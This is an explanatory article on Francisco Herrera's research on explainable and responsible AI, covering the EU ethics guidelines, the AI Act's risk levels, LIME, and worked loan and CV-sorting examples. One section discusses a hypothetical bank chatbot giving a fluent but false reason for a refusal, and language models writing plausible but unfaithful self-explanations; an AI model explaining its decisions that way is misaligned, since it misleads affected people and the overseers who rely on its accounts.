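# Francisco Herrera on trustworthy AI, explainability and responsible AI regulation

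## Herrera and the European framework behind his work

Francisco Herrera Triguero (born 1966) is a Spanish computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Granada. Since about 2019 he has written, nearly always with co-authors, on how people can understand, check and regulate AI systems. Most of this work draws on the ethics guidelines that an expert group advising the European Commission published in 2019 and on the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

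### Career and posts

Herrera took a master's degree in 1988 and a doctorate in 1991, both in mathematics at the University of Granada, according to ADIA Lab's *Professor Francisco Herrera*. He then became known for his work in computational intelligence, the part of AI that borrows its methods from nature and from everyday human reasoning. He worked on evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select candidate solutions over many generations, and fuzzy systems, which reason with degrees of truth instead of true or false. He applied both to data mining, the search for patterns in large sets of data. He was still speaking about computational intelligence in May 2019, when he joined Spain's Royal Academy of Engineering with a speech on intelligent systems inspired by nature, according to Universidad de Granada's *El catedrático de la UGR Francisco Herrera toma posesión como miembro* (2019). His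 first major text on explainable AI came out later that year.

In 2017 he founded DaSCI, the Andalusian Research Institute in Data Science and Computational Intelligence, which DaSCI's *Presentation* describes as a joint initiative of the universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba. His last day as director was 15 May 2026, and Isaac Triguero succeeded him the next day, according to the university's staff notices, *Ceses (2 de julio de 2026)* and *Nombramientos (1 de julio de 2026)*. Some profiles, including ADIA Lab's, still list him as director.

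Herrera has also advised the Spanish government. In July 2020 it chose him for its new Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, a consultative body on the safe and ethical use of AI, according to Universidad de Granada's *El catedrático de la UGR Francisco Herrera formará parte del Consejo Asesor* (2020). The official biography that La Moncloa, the seat of the Spanish government, issued in April 2026 says he served on the council from 2021 to 2023. It also lists his current post as vice-president, for the academic sector, of the committee that guides the Ideas Lab of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. Members serve for one year, so his term should run into the spring of 2027. La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio* states that the committee advises on strategy and proposes experts for working groups, and that its reports are not binding. In June 2026 the committee added groups on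 minors and the labour market to its existing ones on women and disinformation, according to the ministry's press release *El Laboratorio de Ideas de la AESIA abre nuevas líneas de trabajo* (2026).

As of late 2026, Herrera holds his chair at Granada, his seat in the academy and the vice-presidency of AESIA's Ideas Lab. The Ideas Lab post is relevant to reading his work on European regulation, because in it he advises the people who apply that regulation. AESIA belongs to the Ministry for Digital Transformation, and European recovery money that passed through the ministry helped pay for his 2025 paper on responsible AI systems.

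### Four texts and the question of who wrote what

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) surveys about 400 contributions on how to make the workings of machine-learning models understandable. It was published in a journal in 2020 and is usually cited with that date. The survey defines an explainable AI as one that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear to them. Herrera is listed last among the twelve authors, who came from Granada, the Basque research centre Tecnalia, the telecommunications company Telefónica and several French institutions.

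The next text, *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Díaz-Rodríguez et al., 2023), widened the subject from explanation to the whole of AI ethics and law. It introduced the notion of a responsible AI system, one whose auditability and accountability are ensured under the rules of its field. Its six authors are Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, Javier Del Ser, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, Marcos López de Prado, Enrique Herrera-Viedma and Herrera, who is again listed last.

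Herrera's keynote paper of the same year, *Toward Responsible Artificial Intelligence systems*, accompanied his invited lectures. It is a few pages long and has no co-authors. The fourth text, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025), discusses the subject at length and proposes a roadmap for designing such systems. Andrés Herrera-Poyatos is the first of its six authors. Fei-Yue Wang is new to the group, while Del Ser, López de Prado, Herrera-Viedma and Herrera were already in it in 2023. In January 2026 they revised the paper and retitled it *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems*.

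The ideas associated with Herrera come mostly from papers that list him last of twelve or last of six authors. In many sciences the last place goes to the senior researcher, who may have conceived the work, supervised it or done much less, so the order of names doesn't show which role he played. A note on the 2023 paper lists Díaz-Rodríguez and Del Ser as equal contributors and corresponding authors. Del Ser was also the corresponding author of the XAI survey and, like Herrera, co-wrote all three of the joint papers. He is as good a candidate as Herrera for the central figure in this line of work.

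In the keynote paper, Herrera sets out under his own name the pillars and requirements of trustworthy AI, the contrast between trustworthy and responsible AI, and the definition of a responsible AI system. He holds these positions but did not necessarily originate them, since he cites the joint paper for the definition and thanks its authors for the discussions behind the lecture. The keynote omits two well-known proposals: the audience-based definition of explainability, and the use of regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which developers test a system under a regulator's supervision. Within the four texts, the only evidence that he holds these views is his co-authorship. The opening of the 2025 paper repeats paragraphs of the keynote almost word for word, so at least some of the joint text was originally his.

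### The expert group's principles, pillars and requirements

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines derive four principles from fundamental rights, then use those principles to set out seven requirements that a developer can start to work on. Díaz-Rodríguez, Herrera and their colleagues build on this framework, though they also review the ten principles that UNESCO proposed in 2021 and the five that Telefónica wrote for itself.

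Respect for human autonomy means that people who interact with an AI system keep control over their own decisions and can take part in democratic life. A system may not deceive, manipulate or herd them. Prevention of harm means protecting people's dignity and their mental and physical integrity. It also covers collective harms, such as damage to a society's politics or the natural environment, and calls for particular care where one side knows more or has more power than the other.

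Fairness requires, substantively, that benefits and burdens be distributed justly, without unfair bias or stigma, and, procedurally, that people be able to contest a decision and seek redress. For people to do so, someone must be identifiable as responsible for the decision, and the process behind it must be explainable. Fairness therefore depends partly on the fourth principle, which the expert group called "explicability" and Herrera's co-authored papers call explainability. This principle requires transparent processes, openness about what a system can do and what it is for, and, as far as possible, decisions that can be explained to the people they affect.

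The, words "as far as possible" matter because it isn't always possible to tell which combination of inputs led a complex model to a particular output. In such cases, the expert group asked instead for traceability, auditability and honest communication about the system's capabilities. How much it demanded depended on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be. Auditing thus entered the European framework partly as a substitute for explanations that nobody could give, and the later emphasis on audits in the work of Herrera and his co-authors originates there.

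The principles can also conflict. The expert group gave the example of predictive policing, which might prevent harm by reducing crime but intrudes on liberty and privacy. The group did not rank the principles to settle such cases, and asked practitioners to reason through them using evidence.

Trustworthy AI, in this scheme, stands on three pillars for the whole of a system's life. It is lawful, meaning that it complies with the legislation that applies to it. It is ethical, which covers what the law leaves open. And it is robust, both technically and socially, because a system that its makers built with good intentions can still do damage. The seven requirements spell this out:

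1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed choices about a system, and someone can supervise it and step in.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks, gives accurate and reproducible results, and has a fallback when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: personal data stay protected, and the data in use are of good quality and open only to those with a reason to see them.
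4. Transparency: developers can trace how a system reached its output, explain it, and tell people that they are dealing with an AI.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, works for people of differing abilities, and takes account of those it affects.
6. Societal and environmental wellbeing: developers weigh the effects on the environment, on social life and on democracy.
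7. Accountability: outsiders or internal auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

Herrera's keynote paper calls all seven "technical requirements". The label fits robustness and much of privacy, where an engineer can choose a method and measure the result, but it fits wellbeing and accountability poorly because these depend on institutions as much as on code. The expert group treated auditability as one element of accountability, while Herrera and his co-authors list the two separately, as equals.

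### The AI Act's risk levels

The guidelines are voluntary, and the expert group left the lawful pillar largely to legislators. The AI Act supplies much of that pillar. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and both 2023 texts describe it as a draft. The final text, Regulation 2024/1689, dates from 13 June 2024. The Act's basic approach is to sort AI systems by the risk of their use and impose stricter duties as the risk grows. Summaries usually list four risk levels.

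| Level | Treatment under the Act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Banned | Scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified disadvantages |
| High risk | Allowed under strict duties | Software that sorts job applications |
| Limited risk | Allowed, with a duty of disclosure | A chatbot, whose users must learn that they are talking to a machine |
| Minimal risk | No new duties, though companies may adopt voluntary codes | A spam filter |

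The same technique can have different risk levels depending on its use. A text classifier that filters out junk mail carries minimal risk, but a very similar one that filters out job applications carries high risk.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat the two lowest risk levels as one, which hides the duty of disclosure. Their example of a banned practice is "government social scoring". The Commission's 2021 draft banned social scoring only by governments, but the final Act also bans it for private companies. General-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks, do not fit neatly into any of the four rows. The final Act gives their providers separate duties that were not in the draft.

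A system can reach the high-risk level by two routes, which the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* distinguishes. Some systems form part of products that already fall under safety legislation, such as toys or medical devices. Others stand alone and mainly threaten fundamental rights. For the stand-alone systems the Act's third annex, which INNOQ's *Annex III* summarises, lists eight areas:

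1. Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or inferring their emotions.
2. Critical infrastructure, such as safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity.
3. Education and vocational training, such as scoring exams or detecting cheating.
4. Employment and the management of workers, such as filtering CVs.
5. Essential private and public services, such as credit scoring or decisions on welfare benefits.
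6. Law enforcement, such as assessing the reliability of evidence.
7. Migration, asylum and border control, such as helping officials to examine visa applications.
8. Justice and democratic processes, such as helping a judge to apply the law to the facts of a case.

The headings don't show exactly which systems each area covers. Under biometrics, for instance, the text of Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Two of the examples in Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues do not fit the final text. They list robot-assisted surgery under essential services, but it is classed as high-risk under the law on medical devices. For border control, they list checking travel documents, which the draft included but the final annex expressly excludes. Their eight headings are correct, but a developer should take the details from the annex.

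Not every system in a listed area counts as high-risk. The final Act exempts those that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task, unless they profile individuals. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, has since postponed the high-risk duties and added two prohibitions, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records.

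Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues list these as risk mitigation, documentation, clear information for users, good data, activity logs, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements make much of the expert group's list legally binding. Oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency each have a counterpart, and the duty to examine training data for bias covers part of fairness. Societal and environmental wellbeing has no counterpart, and the Act leaves environmental sustainability mostly to voluntary codes.

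The law turns transparency into two requirements. A company that uses a high-risk system must receive enough information to interpret its output. If the company then uses that output to make a significant decision about a person, that person can, in most of the eight areas, demand a clear explanation of the system's role. A bank's risk department and a rejected loan applicant are unlikely to find the same explanation useful.

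## What Herrera and his co-authors mean by explainable AI

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues put that difference between readers at the centre of their definition of explainable AI.

### From Gunning's definition to the audience

Herrera and his co-authors began with David Gunning, who ran the explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning wanted machine-learning techniques that would let people understand AI systems, trust them to the right degree and manage them. Herrera and his co-authors objected that this covers understanding and trust but omits other reasons for wanting an explanation, such as checking fairness or finding out whether a model will work in a new setting. They also rejected a looser definition of explainable AI as AI that produces explanations of how it works, because it leaves out the purpose of those explanations.

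They then turned to the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear. When a model gives the explanation, which details or reasons are right and whether they make anything clear both depend on the audience. Herrera and his co-authors therefore included the audience in their definition. For a given audience, an AI is explainable if it "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand".

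This wording also omits the purposes that Gunning left out. The authors treat them as implied, and elsewhere in the survey they match nine purposes to the audiences that usually have them. They match fairness, for instance, to regulators and the people a decision affects. But one person can have several purposes. In *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Herrera (2024) discusses a critique by Timo Freiesleben and Gunnar König that gives an example. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know that their age counted against them, but this doesn't help them get a different decision next time, since they can't change their age.

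The survey also tries to separate five words that researchers often use interchangeably:

- Understandability: a person can grasp what a model does without an account of its internal structure.
- Comprehensibility: a learning algorithm can represent what it has learned in a form that people can follow.
- Interpretability: a person can get the meaning of a model in terms they understand.
- Explainability: there is an interface between people and a decision-maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to people.
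- Transparency: a model is understandable by itself.

The authors list interpretability and transparency separately but also use both for the same passive characteristic of a model. They contrast this with explainability, which is active and covers whatever a model does to clarify how it works. Most of the survey relies on this contrast. Understandability is the most basic of the five terms, and it depends on the person as much as on the model, which is why the definition has to specify an audience.

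By July 2024 other publications had cited the survey more than 7,200 times. Those publications don't necessarily accept its definition, and many may cite it for the taxonomy, though some build on the definition. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025), for example, applies it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and interprets it as making explainability depend on context and role. In his 2024 paper Herrera conceded that the field lacks an agreed definition and proposed this as the one it could converge on.

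### Transparent models and explanations added afterwards

The taxonomy first separates models that people can understand as they are from models that need a post-hoc explanation. Transparency comes in three grades, which a decision tree can illustrate. A small tree is simulatable because a person can work through all of it by hand. A bigger tree may be only decomposable, because each input and each split still makes sense but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. If the tree grows further and its features become complicated, it is only algorithmically transparent, which means that people can still use mathematical tools to analyse how it gets from input to output. Each grade includes the weaker ones, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

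| Model family | How it predicts | Post-hoc explanation it usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | Adds up weighted inputs | None |
| Decision trees | Follows a branching series of tests | None |
| K-nearest neighbours | Looks up the most similar known cases | None |
| Rule-based learners | Applies if-then rules | None |
| Generalised additive models | Adds up a separate curve for each input | None |
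| Bayesian models | Combines conditional probabilities in a network | None |
| Tree ensembles | Pools the predictions of many trees | Simplification or feature relevance |
| Support vector machines | Draws a boundary between classes | Simplification or local explanation |
| Multi-layer neural networks | Passes inputs through layers of artificial neurons | Simplification, feature relevance or visualisation |
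| Convolutional networks | Detects patterns in images, layer by layer | Feature relevance or visualisation |
| Recurrent networks | Processes a sequence while keeping a memory of it | Feature relevance |

The table's "None" is true only for some audiences. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit that a lay reader may need charts to follow even a logistic regression. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when reading probabilities, and in 46% when the same results were given as natural frequencies ("10 out of every 100"). The top half of the table therefore describes models as they appear to a trained person, which fits poorly with a definition that makes explainability depend on the audience.

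The survey distinguishes six kinds of post-hoc explanation for opaque models. Text explanations put the model's reasons into words, and visual explanations show its behaviour in pictures. Explanation by example uses representative cases, while feature relevance scores each input's influence on the output. Explanation by simplification uses a simpler model that imitates the original. Local explanations cover only a small set of cases, often those close to a single decision. The kinds overlap, and the best-known method belongs to two of them.

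That method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. It builds a simplified model that holds only locally. It needs no access to the inside of the opaque model, which we can call f, only the chance to feed it inputs and record the outputs. To explain the prediction for one case x, LIME proceeds as follows:

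1. Break x into parts that a person can recognise, such as patches of an image or entries on a loan form.
2. Make many variants of x by changing or removing some of those parts.
3. Run each variant z through the model and record the output f(z).
4. Give each variant a weight πₓ(z), which is larger the more closely z resembles x.
5. Fit a simple model g, usually a linear one with few terms, to the recorded outputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

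In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) is the simple model that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where the sum runs over all the variants. L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood of x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, for example the number of inputs that g uses. The first term rewards accuracy about the model and the second rewards simplicity. The audience comes in only through Ω: a reader who can take in two factors needs a heavier penalty than one who can take in ten.

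The method is weakest at its second step. Some of the variants will be unlike any of the model's training data, and Freiesleben and König point out that models generally perform poorly on such cases. LIME may then accurately describe behaviour that has no bearing on real decisions.

### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with an invented model that has three inputs:

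score = 40 + I − D − 12M

I is the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros, D the percentage of income that goes on debt repayments, and M the number of missed payments in the past two years. The bank lends at 30 points or more. An applicant who earns €28,000, spends 35% of it on repayments and has missed one payment scores 40 + 28 − 35 − 12 = 21, so the bank refuses the loan. Anyone can check the sum by hand, so the model is simulatable, but it still needs explaining in different ways.

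The applicant wants to know why the loan was refused and what would change the decision. The application fell 9 points short and the missed payment took off 12, so without it the loan would have been approved. Cutting repayments to 26% of income would also have been enough. A higher income would help in two ways, because it adds points itself and also lowers the percentage spent on repayments, which are fixed at €9,800 a year. An income of about €32,400 would therefore be enough. An explanation that varies one input at a time would miss the second effect and put the target at €37,000, nearly €5,000 too high.

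A developer who wants to see whether the model behaves as intended can compare the refused applicant with a typical one. The typical applicant earns €34,000, spends 30% on repayments, has missed no payments and scores 44. The refused applicant scores 23 points lower, losing 6 for income, 5 for debt and 12 for the missed payment. SHAP, a popular feature-relevance method, divides a prediction among the inputs in this way for more complicated models too. The developer might notice that one missed payment weighs as much as €12,000 of income and ask whether the data justify it.

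The regulator is mainly interested in the pattern across many decisions. Suppose the bank approved 60% of men (300 of 500) and 45% of women (225 of 500). Sex is not an input, so the gap must come through the three inputs the model does use. Neither the applicant's explanation nor the developer's would reveal it. The audience-based definition accommodates all three explanations, which differ but are all true of the same model.

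### Whether a false explanation can count

Now suppose the bank's chatbot tells the applicant that they were refused because they had not been in their current job long enough. This explanation is clear, gives a reason and suits its audience, but the model has no input for time in the job. The explanation meets the definition only if the words "its functioning" are read so loosely that clarity is enough. On a strict reading it fails, because it describes the functioning of some other model.

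The rest of the survey supports the strict reading. Its entry for explainability requires an accurate proxy, and a later passage on the "approximation dilemma" calls for explanations that are simple enough for their audience but still representative of the model. But the definition gets quoted without those passages, so it would be safer to include in it the condition that the details or reasons must be faithful to how the model works.

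Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, moves partway toward the strict reading. He repeats the definition unchanged and then names four qualities of an explanation. It is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, truthful if it agrees with facts about the world, plausible if its audience finds it understandable and convincing, and contrastive if it shows why the model produced this output and not another. He warns that language models can write plausible explanations that are not faithful. He still treats faithfulness as one mark of a good explanation, which has to be traded off against the others, whereas the strict reading requires it of anything that counts as an explanation of the model.

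Herrera uses a worked example to show the strength of explanation in natural language, but it shows at least as well how easily an explanation can become unfaithful to the model, which he warns about. A system refuses a loan and has SHAP values for the decision: −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an income of $25,000, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The system turns these into a friendly paragraph that mentions the score, the income and the employment but leaves out the debt, although debt mattered more than employment. It adds that the score is below the minimum usually associated with approval, which no SHAP value could show. When asked about a higher income, the system replies that about $43,000 would probably change the decision. That may be right, but checking it requires running the model again, and the example doesn't mention anyone doing so.

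*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test of whether a language model's explanations of its own answers are faithful or merely plausible. An observer sees the model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts its answer to a slightly different question. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. The chatbot's explanation about the job fails this test, because an observer who believes it will expect the same applicant with ten more years in the job to get the loan, but the score is still 21.

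The paper concludes that self-explanations do help observers predict behaviour. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, is far more pessimistic. It warns that general-purpose models create an illusion of explainability, because they supply a fluent justification for every output and most users cannot tell it from genuine reasoning. Both papers can be right, because explanations may help on average and still mislead in particular cases. The average benefit is little help to a refused applicant whose own explanation is misleading. Predicting behaviour is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. If a model uses postcodes, and postcodes correlate with income, "your income was too low" will predict most of its decisions while naming the wrong cause. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness, and *Navigating Disagreement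 Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines the conflicts between existing measures.

Some arguments support leaving things out of an explanation, but they don't support giving reasons that played no part in the decision. In his 2024 paper, Herrera reports the philosopher John Zerilli's view that the field has been broadly right to put interpretability before completeness, and that an explanation good enough to assess a decision will often do. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes the opposite of the chatbot's failure, an explanation that is faithful to the model but that no one can use. The applicant, for example, doesn't need the developer's comparison with a typical customer.

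### Rudin's objection and the price of transparency

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from the same problem and wants developers to use models that are interpretable from the start for decisions with serious consequences. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful to the original model, because if it were, one could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about one case in ten, and the person concerned can't know whether theirs is one of them.

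Rudin denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate, which is the usual objection to using them. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules that use age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that American courts used.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that complex models are not inherently more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the features are of good quality. Complex models are more flexible, which helps when the pattern to be learned is complicated and there are enough varied data to learn it from. They expect a real trade-off between performance and interpretability only under those conditions, and they hope better explanation methods will reduce it. They illustrate this hope with a chart that they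 describe as tentative and that isn't based on measurements.

The two positions are therefore closer than the titles suggest. Credit scoring mostly uses tables of named quantities such as income and debt, and for such tasks the survey's own reasoning favours trying a transparent model first. Rudin's advice is hardest to follow for image and language systems, which now attract the most attention. As Herrera noted in 2024, it is impractical to describe a picture by a list of hand-made features, and no simulatable model has ability comparable to a language model's.

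### Accepting some opacity

Herrera's later papers respond to such systems by broadening what explanation should involve. He cites a 2023 review he wrote with Sajid Ali and others for the view that a theory of explanation should cover the data as well as the model and the post-hoc methods. In 2024 he proposed judging the field's maturity by its practicality, governance and auditability, because explanations help outsiders check a system. In *Reflections and attentiveness on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025), he kept those three criteria and added that researchers must say why, and for what purpose, an explanation is needed. The 2020 definition had left the purpose implicit. In *Co-Explainers* (2026), Herrera, García and colleagues argue that a single fixed explanation is poorly suited to joint work between people and AI, and they call for an exchange over several rounds.

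In *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (May 2025), Herrera and Calderón distinguish accidental opacity, which comes from poor documentation, bad interfaces or secrecy, from opacity *per se*, which comes from the model's complexity and remains even for experts. They propose that developers first remove the accidental opacity, then limit the rest by using tools such as LIME to produce approximate explanations of the model's outputs and by stating the conditions under which anyone may use the model. Where explanation still falls short, trust has to rest on institutions, through audits, human oversight and a way to complain. They argue that citizens trust public health bodies on vaccines without knowing the biochemistry.

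One of their hypothetical cases applies the third stage to loans. A group of banks uses a deep-learning model, and the explanations of its refusals vary widely between similar applicants. Even accurate explanations make no sense to customers, and marginalised applicants do worse for reasons that no single variable accounts for. The regulator therefore requires the banks to publish approval gaps between groups, undergo continuing audits with synthetic data and have the model recertified before they update it. An ethics board can investigate, and applicants can take a refusal to an ombudsperson.

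These measures would probably catch the gap between men and women in the invented example above, though they do less for the individual applicant. The authors hold that what matters is whether people can challenge a decision, but a challenge needs grounds, and an ombudsperson who can't find out why the model refused someone has little to examine. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* argues that if no one can explain why a loan was refused, the applicant has no meaningful way to appeal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further and calls opacity a "legitimacy defect", because people subject to power can recognise it as rightful only if they receive reasons they can evaluate. In the EU, the AI Act also requires a bank to explain the system's role to a refused applicant, and pointing to audits would not meet that duty.

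Rudin's objection also applies to the loan case. The opacity there counts as irreducible once the banks have chosen deep learning, but they could have chosen a different method. Under Herrera and Calderón's framework, if oversight keeps finding bias or failed explanations, it can force a redesign, including a switch to a simpler algorithm. That happens after the harm has appeared, whereas Rudin would have the banks try the simpler model first. Herrera and Calderón describe the framework as conceptual and not yet fully operational, so there is no evidence on whether or how often such redesigns would happen.

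The idea has nevertheless become a settled part of Herrera's position. The final version of *Opacity as a feature, not a flaw* (Herrera Triguero and Calderón Cuadrado, 2026) was published in March 2026. Two months later, *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability* (Herrera, Gama and colleagues, 2026) called opacity a structural feature of complex models and asked that explanations stay within what anyone can justifiably claim to know about those models. That condition would rule out the chatbot's invented reason, which the 2020 wording does not clearly do.

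## Trustworthy AI and responsible AI systems

If audits have to make up for explanations that nobody can give, it matters what an auditor checks and who is accountable when a system fails. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues addressed both questions in 2023. They describe everything that might give people reason to trust an AI system, then select the parts that someone can check and enforce. They call a system that meets these narrower demands a responsible AI system.

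### The four axes

The first of their four axes is the ethical principles that international bodies, governments and companies have published. The lists vary in length, but the authors find that all of them refer to human rights and include the principle that people should remain responsible for decisions.

The second axis is the philosophy of AI ethics, which they present as a set of tasks. Researchers should question assumptions about AI, such as the claim that a chatbot is sentient, and look closely at what people use AI for. They should discuss the most pressing problems it causes now, examine policy documents critically, and ask whether AI deserves so much attention when climate change and poverty need it too. In one example, a chatbot encourages someone to take their own life. Many people contributed to the technology, so responsibility is hard to assign, but the company may still need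 to answer to the family.

The third axis is regulation by risk, and the fourth is the expert group's pillars and requirements. The axes overlap a good deal. The expert group derived its requirements from ethical principles, which belong to the first axis, and its lawful pillar covers the same subject as the third. The authors also concede that lists of principles are insufficient, because a gap remains between them and the technology, standards and laws that should put them into practice. They use the notion of a responsible AI system to try to narrow that gap.

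### Human oversight as an example of the method

The paper explains what each of the seven requirements means, why it matters for trust and how developers can meet it. Human agency and oversight means keeping people in control of their own decisions, and it matters because they need to be able to overrule a system. Developers can meet it through three forms of supervision, which the paper takes from the expert group: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

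*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each form and adds a fourth, in which people don't intervene.

| Form | What people can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Intervene in every decision cycle | A physician reviews each diagnosis the system suggests |
| Human on the loop | Intervene in the design and monitor the system in operation | An operator watches an autonomous vehicle remotely and steps in only in emergencies |
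| Human in command | Oversee the whole activity and its effects on society, and override decisions | Regulators set ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare |
| Human out of the loop | Nothing while the system runs | Machines fit car parts on a fully automated assembly line |

The regulators in the third row don't fit the 2023 definition well because they can't override individual diagnoses. A hospital director who can switch the system off would be a better example. More supervision isn't always better, and the expert group warned that keeping a human in the loop is often impossible or undesirable.

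The "how" part of the method gives little detail on human oversight. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues say that the right form of oversight depends on the application and that existing methods are largely specific to one domain, but they give no test of whether the supervision works. A recruiter who approves 300 rejections in an afternoon is formally in the loop but may not have read any of them. Kowald and colleagues criticize overviews such as the 2023 paper for concentrating on defining trustworthy AI and neglecting how to evaluate it, which is a fair criticism in the case of oversight.

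### The definition of a responsible AI system

According to Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, a responsible AI system "requires ensuring auditability and accountability during its design, development and use". Both must follow the system's specifications and "the applicable regulation of the domain of practice" in which people will use it.

Auditability lets an auditor check a system, chiefly before deployment, against the rules of its sector, general AI law and the specifications of the particular application. For software that sorts job applications, these would include employment law, the AI Act and possibly a maximum error rate that the developer promised the buyer. Once an audit has confirmed that the system complies, accountability establishes who is liable for decisions based on its output. The authors associate accountability mainly with the period after deployment, when the provider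 has to monitor the system, although the definition applies both auditability and accountability throughout the system's life.

They separate responsible AI from trustworthy AI, which they call "a broader umbrella" that contains responsible AI and adds other requirements that help create trust. The separation has a practical purpose, because an auditor can check whether a system keeps logs but would struggle to certify that it benefits future generations, which is part of the societal wellbeing requirement. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) offers some outside support for treating responsibility as a separate idea. It compares ten reviews of AI ethics guidelines and finds responsibility among the most frequent principles, although responsibility isn't one of the expert group's seven requirements.

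In the 2025 paper, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reword the definition so that a responsible AI system is one that itself "ensures auditability and accountability". This wording is slightly worse, because software can keep the records an auditor needs but can't make anyone liable. Laws, contracts and managers do that, and the 2023 wording allowed for them.

### The 2025 roadmap, applied to a CV-sorting tool

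The 2025 paper turns the definition into a sequence of steps. In a hypothetical case that illustrates them, a software company builds a tool that sorts applications for accounting jobs into "interview" and "reject", and a Spanish employer buys it. Recruitment is one of the AI Act's high-risk areas, so the tool needs an audit.

The developer begins with the operational design domain, a concept common in automated driving. This domain defines the conditions under which the tool should work, including its users, data, location and task. Here the users are recruiters, the CVs are in Spanish and the applicants trained in Spain. The specification allows errors in at most 10% of applications, where an error is any result that two experienced recruiters would reverse.

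The next step is data quality. The developer has 20,000 past applications, some of which record whether the person later passed probation. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues require "point-in-time" data, meaning that a system making a decision at time *t* may train only on data available at time *t*. Suppose the tool has a 4% error rate in tests when it can use the probation field and 8% when it can't. Only the second figure is realistic, because nobody knows a new applicant's probation result. AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* offers non-binding recommendations on the AI Act's data duties, written while harmonised European standards were still pending.

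In model design, the domain and the data determine which safeguards the model needs. Under the roadmap, a responsible system should recognise inputs unlike its training data and then either warn the user or decline to make a prediction. Suppose this developer leaves that safeguard out but does work through ALTAI, the expert group's 2020 self-assessment checklist, which the roadmap places at this stage.

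An auditor then tests the tool on 2,000 previously unseen applications and finds 160 errors, or 8%. The auditor also checks the documentation, logs and arrangements for human oversight, and finds no breach of employment law. The tool then receives certification, an official statement that it meets the relevant standards, which applies only within the tool's stated domain.

After deployment, the employer monitors the tool by having recruiters reread a random 500 of about 5,000 applications each month, including rejected ones. For five months they find about 40 errors a month, or 8%. In the sixth they find 70, or 14%. If the true rate were still 8%, the standard deviation would be √(500 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 6 errors. The result is almost five standard deviations above the expected 40, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

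Incident analysis shows that the employer had started advertising abroad. Among applicants who trained outside Spain, the tool gets a third of the cases wrong. To limit the harm, the employer sends all their applications straight to a recruiter. The developer then redesigns the tool by extending its operational design domain to foreign qualifications, collecting suitable examples, retraining the model and adding the missing warning. The new version has to pass another audit.

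| Check | Applications | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |
| Month six, trained in Spain | 380 | 30 | 7.9% |
| Month six, trained abroad | 120 | 40 | 33.3% |
| Month six, all | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| Second audit, trained in Spain | 1,500 | 120 | 8% |
| Second audit, trained abroad | 500 | 55 | 11% |
| Second audit, all | 2,000 | 175 | 8.75% |

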